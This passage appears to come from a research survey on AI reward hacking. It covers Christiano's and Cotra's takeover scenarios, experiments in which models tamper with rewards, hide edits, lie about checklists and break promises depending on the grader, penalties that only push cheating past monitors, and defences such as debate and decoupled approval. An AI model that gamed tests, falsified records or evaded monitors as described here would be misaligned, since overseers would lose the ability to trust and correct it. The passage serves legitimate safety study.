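The flagging rates call for caution because the categories cover missing data and wrongly attributed results as well as falsified scores, regardless of intent. When the researchers tested the auditor with planted edits, it caught 75% of the tampering but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten independent harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers wrote the harmless test edits to resemble tampering.

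### Checks that use other evidence

The right check depends on what the system could have altered. For the online shop, three simple checks would give these results.

| Check | Edited log | Timer that stops early | Rewritten scoring script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with a copy that left the machine after each reading | Exposes it | Misses it, because both copies contain the wrong reading | Misses it |
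| Recalculate the score with a clean script | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| Time the pages from a separate device | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it only if someone also scores the new times |

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do machine-learning work, combines three kinds of evidence. It takes a digital fingerprint of the scoring code to detect edits, logs every attempt to open restricted data, and compares the reported score with one computed by trusted code. If the scores differ but there is no other sign of interference, the benchmark classifies the run as inconclusive rather than as tampering.

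The benchmark also shows why evaluators need more than one safeguard. An agent can still read the test answers during training if evaluators only score its work with a clean copy of the code, and it can still edit the scoring code if they only block access to the answers. The benchmark's strictest setting uses both safeguards.

Comparing physical instruments is harder, because two honest instruments rarely give identical readings. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) deals with this in arms control, where inspectors may have to rely on radiation detectors that somebody has altered. The method gives a detector a range of inputs and compares its output with reference readings for the same inputs. For two radiation counts $a$ and $b$, a suitable measure of disagreement is

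$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

Chance alone gives an average of about 1. Counts of 400 and 430 give 1.1, which is unremarkable, but counts of 400 and 500 give 11. An average far below 1 over many readings is also suspicious, because the two sets match more closely than chance should allow and someone may have copied one from the other. Evaluators also have to allow for the number of comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

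Evaluators can test a grader the same way, by submitting work they know is bad. If the grader gives it full marks, the grader is broken. This test would have exposed the function that o3 substituted, but it could miss a grader altered to be lenient only towards one system's work. The bad examples should therefore look like they came from that system.

Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of giving evaluators a separate instrument. If a robot relies on the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens makes its work harder, but the robot loses nothing by covering a camera that only the evaluators use. Evaluators should still have their own camera, placed where the robot can't reach it.

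The most direct check is to examine the outcome itself, such as by counting the stock in the warehouse or using the shop as an ordinary customer. This avoids the system's records, but it is often slow, and some outcomes take years to appear. Evaluators can save time by inspecting a random sample, as they would when looking for false reports. Even one falsified log entry is a good reason to recheck the whole batch using another source, because it casts doubt on every entry the system could have edited, while an ordinary mistake may affect only one result.

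### When the system can reach every source

Independent sources help only if some of them stay accurate. If a system can alter them all, ten matching logs are as consistent with complete tampering as with success. Suppose an evaluator thinks a deployment has a 60% chance of succeeding, and every failure would produce a full set of convincing false records. After finding the records perfect, the evaluator should still think the chance is 60%. If only half of failures would produce such records, the estimate should rise to 75%.

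Developers can protect some evidence from tampering by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. That is a prediction about future systems, and METR caught o3 reward hacking with little more than a search for strange scores and some careful reading. But evaluators can't tell from the cases they noticed how many others went undetected.

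A few kinds of evidence are harder to corrupt. A system can't change a copy of the records that was stored out of its reach before it gained access to them, although the copy doesn't cover what happened later. Real harm may eventually become obvious to people outside the evaluation, but by then they may be unable to reverse it. An honest reporter of the kind Christiano, Cotra and Xu described would solve the problem more directly, but current detectors are not reliable enough to take its place.

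Before a system starts work, evaluators should decide which source to protect. If they wait until they suspect tampering, they may have no trustworthy way to check whether the system has already altered it.

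## Judging whether small exploits lead to larger ones

A falsified log usually does limited damage. Much of the concern about reward hacking is that a system that learns small exploits may go on to larger ones and eventually take control away from people. This could happen because the system plans ahead and predicts that only a large exploit would last. It could also happen without planning, if training that rewards one kind of cheating makes other kinds more likely.

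### Why only an uncorrectable exploit would pay

Suppose a system cares only about the score that finally stands in its training data. Honest work earns it a score of $h$, between 0 and 1. An exploit earns 1 if nobody corrects the score and 0 if somebody does. If the chance of a correction is $p$, the exploit is worth $1-p$ on average, so it beats honest work only when

$$p<1-h$$

With $h=0.8$, falsifying a log is worthwhile only if the chance that people ever correct the score is below 20%. A fake that survives the first review still fails if an audit exposes it a year later. This is why Christiano remarks that falsifying a log would be a mistake even for a system whose only goal was reward. Disempowering people is the exception, since nobody could correct the score afterwards.

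A failed attempt at disempowerment would still earn a low score, so an attempt is also worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. Current systems would almost certainly fail. A system that reasoned this way would therefore behave well for as long as people could correct it, and its record up to that point would look the same as an honest system's.

How far ahead a system looks strongly affects whether it causes small failures before large ones. Christiano described a system that would be satisfied with controlling its own computer for thirty seconds. It would have no reason to wait, so it would cause strange but local failures that would warn people. He also described a system that doesn't want reward at all. It might want to survive, for example, and earn high scores in training only so that training leaves its goals alone. This is known as deceptive alignment, and such a system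 would also behave well until takeover became possible, then change.

### Many systems failing together

Christiano imagined a heavily automated world in which AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single misbehaving system poses little threat there, because the others would stop it or alert people. The danger is that the most capable systems share a flaw because they were trained similarly. Takeover would then become a winning strategy for all of them at about the same time.

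Each system would still have to guess what the others will do. Rebelling is pointless if it expects them to side with people, but may be its best option if it expects them to rebel. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup, which can stay unthinkable for years and then happen quickly. A war could trigger a rebellion by making problems harder to notice and correct. A few systems misbehaving openly could also trigger one, as could systems telling one another that the time is right.

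The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots shows how a small change in one member can determine what a whole group does. In a group of 100 systems, suppose one will rebel on its own, one will rebel after seeing one other do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rebelling. But if the system that needed to see one other rebel needs to see two instead, the first system rebels and no others follow. Tests of each system in isolation would find almost no difference between the two groups.

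Christiano put the likelihood of outcomes like these at "tens of percent", a figure he didn't derive from a calculation, and called his conclusions somewhat speculative. Several uncertain steps can easily produce a number of that size. For example, if four steps each have a 70% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four happening is 24%. But Christiano also thought that you could remove almost any single part of his story and some risk would remain, which simple multiplication doesn't account for. He expected that if the problem was real, laboratory experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

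### Cotra's version

A year earlier, in 2022, the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a more detailed case in the essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold.

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the models could defeat humanity.
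- Training with human feedback on many different tasks is enough to produce models that can do frontier science on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic precautions against takeover.

Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible enough to deserve attention. She adopted the other two as a starting point for discussing precautions, and said this was not because she believed them.

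Her story follows a model called Alex, built by a company called Magma. Training makes Alex a capable planner that understands how its training works. Human evaluators make predictable mistakes, so Alex can score higher by exploiting those mistakes than by being completely honest. It learns to appear safe at all times and to manipulate people when that raises its reward. This does little harm in the laboratory. Magma then releases many copies to do research, the world changes faster than people can follow, and human control weakens. At some point, seizing control of its rewards becomes a better plan for Alex than continuing to please people.

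Everyday safety training doesn't prevent this in Cotra's story, although it does fix problems that would embarrass the fictional company Magma or put off its customers. So Magma could have a model that passes all its safety tests and a good commercial reason to release it.

She simplified the scenario a great deal. Alex goes through a single enormous training run and then enters a world that earlier AI has barely changed, whereas she expected slower progress and more specialised models. She thought the conclusion would survive a more realistic version. Her argument also doesn't require Alex to want reward, because control would help it pursue almost any other goal.

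### Whether training on reward creates a desire for it

The best-known objection to this line of argument is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argued that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming something the system wants. The simplest version of the training method he had in mind, called policy gradient, changes a network after each action according to

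$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The reward $R$ is just a multiplier, so a positive reward makes the action more likely next time, whether or not anything in the network represents reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and putting it away. If the robot later learns what the button does and cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

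Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that want it. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training equally favours a system that seeks red objects and one that seeks reward.

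Christiano replied in the comments that a system with a good understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing actions it expects people to reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first approach over time. The two approaches would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued similarly that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. If raters make a predictable mistake on one task in twenty, a model that aims at their ratings scores higher on that task and equally well on the other nineteen.

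The AI researcher Steven Byrnes defended a weaker form of Turner's claim, that such a system won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward may coincide so closely that the system comes to value the task. If it later becomes able to foresee that some experience would change its values, it may avoid that experience. Training also favours some solutions for reasons other than their scores, such as simplicity. By contrast, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, as recorded in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods.

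In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner defended the original claim but gave up one argument for it. He had argued that a system wouldn't know about reward early enough for training to reinforce a desire for it, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a system that prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. In his view, models that hard-code test answers are finding unintended solutions, and this is little evidence of whether they want reward for its own sake.

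Some readers accepted the distinction but doubted that it mattered much in practice. One suggested that the goal of models like o3 is to "solve the task", where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Such a model would tamper with a test but might not change the reward number itself. The distinction matters more when a system could access the reward computation or continues to learn from rewards after release.

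Turner is right that wanting reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But the replies give good reasons why imperfect rewards could produce something close to that desire, so settling the question requires experiments.

### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first experiment to trace such a path through Christiano's spectrum. According to the company's post *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), they trained a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward, which they had never trained it to do. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues reused the tasks with small changes and described them in detail in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024).

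| Stage | How the model could get a high score |
|---|---|
| Political flattery | Agree with the political views that the user has just described |
| Flattery with tools | Find a file of the user's bad poems and record a good rating for them |
| False checklist (two versions) | Record that a checklist is complete although the model's own items are unfinished |
| Reward tampering (no training) | Edit the program that computes the model's reward |

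In the last task, the user asks how many rounds of training have taken place. No file contains the answer, but the folder contains the reward program and a simple test meant to detect changes to it. A model can hide an edit to the program only by altering the test as well.

Each stage made the next kind of cheating more likely, even before the model had trained on it. The fully trained model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials, which puts its rate below about 0.003% at 95% confidence. The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance.

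Turner argues in a follow-up that the rarity of tampering, at one in 730, supports his view, because the model had an obviously editable reward program and almost always left it alone. That is a fair point against the idea that this model generally wanted reward. But further training can strengthen even a rare behaviour, as long as it sometimes occurs. By the formula that showed how training can magnify flattery, a reward advantage of ten times the penalty strength $\beta$ multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 22,000. That would raise the tampering rate from 0.14% to about 97%.

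Denison and colleagues also tried to get rid of the tampering. Training the model to stop flattering people substantially reduced it, but the model still tampered significantly more often than one that had never seen the tasks. Adding training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness made no significant difference. So correcting a visible exploit may not remove all of its effects on other behaviour.

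This result is about how habits spread in training, not the strategic reasoning in Christiano's argument. A system that plans ahead would skip the exploits that people can correct. The model in this experiment moved from smaller exploits to larger ones, but its trainers had arranged the tasks in that order and rewarded each one.

The researchers also told the model that it was in training and gave it a private space for planning. Anthropic presented the result as the first demonstration that training on milder exploits can lead to reward tampering. It made no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper with their rewards.

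### Finding the exploit by trial and error

Denison and colleagues suggested that exploits as elaborate as a false checklist might be too hard for a model to discover by exploring. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that some models could discover them within a single conversation. They used four OpenAI models with ordinary safety training and did not train them on the tasks. After each low-scoring attempt, a model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again.

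On the harder checklist task, the small model GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of sequences with reflection. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the rate for the most capable models rose as high as 97%. In one conversation on the other checklist task, a model already trained on the two flattery tasks first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete, but after one reflection it planned to lie and then did so.

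Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the reward program. The researchers next trained GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts, task by task, and tested whether it would tamper when it could not reflect. It did so in two of three runs, though very rarely, when the training attempts had included reflection, and never when they had not.

That comparison is weak. The researchers stopped a run whenever a task produced fewer than ten successful examples, and only one of the three runs without reflection completed all the training tasks, compared with two of the three with it. The model also had to cheat on every task to earn a high reward, whereas in normal training most high-scoring attempts are honest. Some apparent lies may have been confused attempts to help, because the model sometimes tried to finish the checklist itself after the instructions had said it was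 too late.

The checklist result is more robust, and it applies directly to how people use AI agents. An agent that retries a task until a score improves is exploring, so its rate of cheating over a whole session can be much higher than its rate on a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of cheating, fifty attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one cheat. Reflection makes the attempts dependent, and in these experiments it raised the rate much more than simple repetition would.

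Exploits spread more easily in some models than in others. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its post *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a tendency to cheat spread from some problems to others much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, possibly for this reason.

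### Learning about reward hacking from documents

If language models begin reinforcement learning with ideas about reward, those ideas might affect what they become. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a language model write two large collections of documents about Claude, one in which Claude always exploits its rewards when it can and one in which it never does. Neither collection contains an example of the behaviour.

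The team trained each model on one of the two collections and then gave it tasks that invited cheating. The table shows the cheating rates for the two most capable models.

| Measure | Model | Before | After documents about a cheating Claude | After documents about an honest Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
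| Reasoning about how to get reward | Largest test model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about how to get reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reading about a cheating Claude roughly doubled how often the models cheated. It had a much larger effect on how often they reasoned about reward, and this effect grew with model size. Even the honest documents increased such reasoning somewhat, probably because some of them explained that following the user's wishes was the best way to get a high reward.

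The most serious exploit was rare. After a simple round of training in how to format answers, Haiku models that had also been trained on documents about Claude cheating tried in 0.09% of cases to replace the function that tested their code, and succeeded in 0.03%. Models that hadn't been trained on those documents tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

More realistic training afterwards reduced these attempts to zero or close to it, though smaller increases in milder exploits sometimes remained. Another experiment suggests that the documents could have a delayed effect. The researchers first trained models to be helpful, until the models hardly ever reasoned about reward, and then put them in an environment that rewarded exploits. All the models began to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

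Hu and colleagues trained the models on between 92 and 150 million tokens of documents about this one subject, all at the end of pretraining, so the effect is probably much stronger than in normal training. They described the work as preliminary. It does show that what a model has read about AI can influence whether it learns to seek reward. A model might seek reward partly because it has read that models do, which complicates both sides of the argument over Turner's essay.

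### When the prompt permits the exploit

Denison and colleagues studied whether milder exploits lead to tampering. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied whether learning to exploit rewards also makes a model worse in ways unrelated to reward, using the kind of reinforcement learning that goes into real products. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the study found that rewarding exploits increased misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to misbehave in those situations.

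MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that it helps to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learns the exploit, but because it is following its instructions, it has less reason to learn a general disregard for what people want. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy because other work has found that undesirable behaviour can still carry over.

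*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer experiments. Misalignment rose around when models learned to exploit their rewards, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to. That comparison can't prove that the exploits caused the change, since the runs may have differed in other ways. The permission experiments are better evidence. Models that exploited their rewards with permission scored about as well on alignment tests as models that never learned the exploits. The damage therefore seems to come less from the exploits themselves than from what a model learns from them about its relationship to the people instructing it.

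The researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief when asked directly, defended it in debate and judged its own exploits more favourably. Yet it still became misaligned when it learned to exploit its rewards. A model's stated belief that an exploit is harmless is therefore poor evidence of how learning the exploit will affect it.

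### Measuring reward-seeking

None of these experiments directly shows whether a model acts on what it believes its grader wants. A model that follows the user's wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader's whenever the user and the grader want the same thing. In July, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

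The easiest test would be to state the grader's preference in a prompt, but the results can be misleading. Capable models may not believe the statement, or may recognise the test and give the answer they think the testers want. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

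Changing only the belief about the grader isn't enough either. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the user, prefers its opposite. In the other story, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is how often the feature appears in a copy's work, the gap is

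$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Suppose $f$ is the use of double quotation marks. If the copy that believes the grader likes them uses them in 70% of programs, and the other copy uses them in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties' preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the user's preference would have a negative gap.

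Percentage points are misleading when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. For most comparisons the researchers therefore used log-odds, where $\text{logit}(R)=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$:

$$\Delta_f=\text{logit}\,R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On three longer sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

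They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing test files. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120B to 86 in the version trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning that exploit had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general.

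### A promise that depends on the grader

The main experiment compared four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different points in training. They came from reinforcement learning intended to make the model more capable, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more, though the increase was large on some sets and uncertain on others. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more sensitive to everything they read.

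The same method can test honesty. In one task, a supervisor asks the model to promise that it won't use a file-editing tool, but the model can't finish the job without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the job by any means and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
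|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded breaking a commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, then made the promise and broke it. The result was similar when the task was to falsify a regulatory report.

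The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before the documents. Most of the change came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. This means the model could behave honestly, but its honesty seems to have depended on who it expected to mark the work. A good result on an honesty test might therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave when it expected a different grader, or none.

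The experiment doesn't settle the argument over Turner's essay. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a job still finishes the job, so it is not choosing reward over a completed task. An example in the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), comes closer to showing that choice. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. But the researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately leaves open whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else.

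The measurement has other limits. It covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the o3 that people used. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check for. The team had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If researchers used it on an unfamiliar model and found no reward-seeking, that might only mean the model hadn't absorbed the documents. A future model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

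Differences between the two sets of documents could bias a single gap, but they are a less likely explanation for the gap's growth between checkpoints, because the checkpoints trained on the same documents. There is also some evidence that other companies' models are aware of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

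### What artificial set-ups show about deployed models

Researchers built nearly all of these situations to make misbehaviour possible, and often likely. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic suggests asking whether a situation like the one in a worrying test transcript could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

Some of the situations are more realistic than others. Few users will leave a model's reward program in a folder for it to edit, but marking its own checklist or retrying until a test passes is part of an agent's ordinary office and programming work. Models have also used some of the same exploits in real evaluations without any special training. For example, o3 replaced METR's grading function. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that sophisticated exploits occur in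 models available to hundreds of millions of people. The artificial experiments add evidence that rewarding such exploits in training can produce worse ones.

It is harder to judge whether models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, because tests can overstate or understate how often they misbehave. Researchers who search for failures adjust their scenarios until they find some, which makes the rates too high for ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes the rates too low. In 2024, Anthropic said that models in everyday use probably had little awareness of their situation unless somebody gave it to them. That claim is out of date, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's test when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

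The experiments also cover only part of the argument for takeover. They show that exploits can spread during training and that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs about a grader. They do not show a model holding back from small exploits while it waits for a large one, but a model that did so successfully would look well behaved in most of these tests. They also do not show several systems coordinating against people. The closest evidence is Vaid's finding that most agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, which is very different from coordinating against people.

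An evaluator who finds that a real model has gamed a test therefore can't use Anthropic's rate of one in 730 as the chance that the model will tamper with its reward. It is more useful to give the model safe opportunities to attempt the next exploit and count how often it does, with enough trials to detect a rare event. If the true rate were one in 730, the evaluator would need about 2,200 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

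## Choosing a response to a discovered exploit

Christiano warned that a system may learn only to avoid getting caught if evaluators respond to an exploit in the obvious way, by giving it a low reward and continuing training. In one of his examples, a system damages the server it runs on, and people give the incident a low rating. The system could have avoided that rating either by behaving well or by making sure that nobody flagged the damage.

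### What a penalty discourages

Suppose an exploit gains 1 point over honest work if it goes unnoticed, and loses 4 points if evaluators catch it. If they catch it with probability $d$, the average gain is

$$(1-d)-4d=1-5d$$

The exploit therefore has a positive expected value when the chance of detection is below 20%. For a gain $g$ and a penalty $L$, the break-even chance of detection is $g/(g+L)$, so with a gain of 1, raising the penalty from 4 to 19 lowers it from 20% to 5%. The table shows both penalties applied to three invented exploits.

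| Exploit | Chance of detection | Average gain with a penalty of 4 | Average gain with a penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited test file | 60% | −2 | −11 |
| Misleading summary | 15% | 0.25 | −2 |
| Altered log that nobody checks | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The larger penalty removes the incentive to write the misleading summary but does nothing about the log. It also makes false alarms more harmful. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest work, a penalty of 19 lowers the average score of honest work by 0.38 points, which pushes the system towards work that looks innocent.

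This is why Christiano doesn't expect steady escalation. A system may make some smaller mistakes early, before it has learned that people respond to bad behaviour by looking harder. After that, half-measures no longer help, so the system either gives up exploits or uses only those it predicts people will miss. In both cases, developers see the failures stop.

Christiano described the risk as overfitting to the problems that people can correct. If developers train away every strange local failure, they lose their warning signs, and the system may learn that bad behaviour succeeds only when it is large in scale. He hoped that nobody would respond to a very serious failure by simply adding it to the training data as an example of what not to do.

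Developers can leave some exploits unpenalised as a partial check on whether a system has learned to avoid exploits in general or only the penalised ones. For example, they could penalise edits to test files but not code that recognises a particular test, then measure how often each occurs. If both become rarer, the system has probably learned something general, but if only the edits do, it has learned which exploit to avoid.

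### What experiments show about penalties

Training strengthens or weakens behaviour that the system has tried. It doesn't calculate whether an exploit is worthwhile, and it can't reinforce one that never comes up. An exploit that a system tries once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts. A penalty can also reduce exploits that nobody caught, because similar behaviours share parts of the same network. When Anthropic trained a model to stop flattering people, the model tampered with its reward less often, though it still did so sometimes.

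Experiments nevertheless confirm that a penalty can cause cheating to continue undetected. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model has to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It also returns the function that tests its answer, so it can cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule about using each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle.

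The researchers' monitor recognised only tests that always pass. The model cheated this way on most attempts when there was no penalty. With a penalty, it stopped doing so entirely, but deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts instead. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the break-even formula predicts for an exploit that the monitor cannot detect. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

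A much smaller model did the same with single words. It answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for including "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged all of these except "indeed". After training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model consistently wrote "indeed". Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them also left high rates of undetected cheating across the six toy tasks.

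Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. They had also trained the puzzle model on some examples of cheating, which made it more likely to discover the undetected exploits.

Further training can work well on failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including flattery and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better than those from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked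 by repeatedly improving benchmark scores. That approach gives much less assurance about a failure that a system has learned to hide than about one that a benchmark captures well.

### Improving the evaluation

If evaluators catch more exploits, they don't need larger penalties. Raising the detection rate for the misleading summary from 15% to 30% changes its average gain from 0.25 to −0.5. Hindsight feedback raises the detection rate by showing evaluators the likely consequences of advice. AI systems can also help by pointing out problems that a person would miss.

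McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

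In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in the other's argument, so it has a reason to look for flaws, and the judge doesn't have to find them unaided. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on reading questions where only the debaters could read the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

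The questions were similar to those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which a single model argued unopposed and training made its arguments more misleading. The comparison suggests that having an opponent helps, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to measure how much.

A dishonest debater may still win by making an argument too complicated to check. If it splits a false claim into a thousand steps, the honest debater may know that one of them is wrong without being able to find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to address this problem and proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent needs, if certain assumptions about the argument's stability hold. The proof doesn't establish that human judges, or arguments about messy real tasks, satisfy those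 assumptions.

Models may also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, August 2026) reported that debate reduces reward hacking when an AI judge supplies the reward. Ward and colleagues cite the same paper for an exploit in which a model tricks an AI judge by impersonating it. They also cite an experiment in which models trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for it to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators often develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

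Debate takes extra computing time and the judge's attention. It also depends on the evidence the debaters have. If both read the same falsified log, an honest debater may be unable to show that it is false, so the evaluator still needs independent records.

### Separating the feedback from the action

Better evaluation doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with evaluators. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives feedback on the action it just took, so an action that corrupts the feedback can raise its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving feedback on a different action from the one the system takes.

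At each step, the system draws two actions, $a$ and $k$, independently from its current policy. It carries out only $a$, and asks an evaluator how desirable $k$ would be in the current situation $s$, taking long-term consequences into account. Training then adjusts the system according to the answer. Similarly, the household robot in the earlier discussion of corrupted rewards learned about the shower while it was in the kitchen.

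Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the evaluator's honest approval of $k$, and let $c$ be the corruption that results from $a$. The system receives

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c$$

Because the system chose $k$ independently of $a$, the average corruption is the same for every action the system might ask about. The corruption therefore cancels out of the average training update, which depends only on how the actions compare.

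For example, suppose useful work deserves 1 point, pressing a button deserves none, and pressing it adds 10 points to any feedback. In ordinary training, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1. If a system with decoupled feedback presses the button half the time, whichever action it asks about gets 5 extra points on average, so working scores 6 and pressing the button scores 5. Because working scores higher, training will gradually make the system press the button less.

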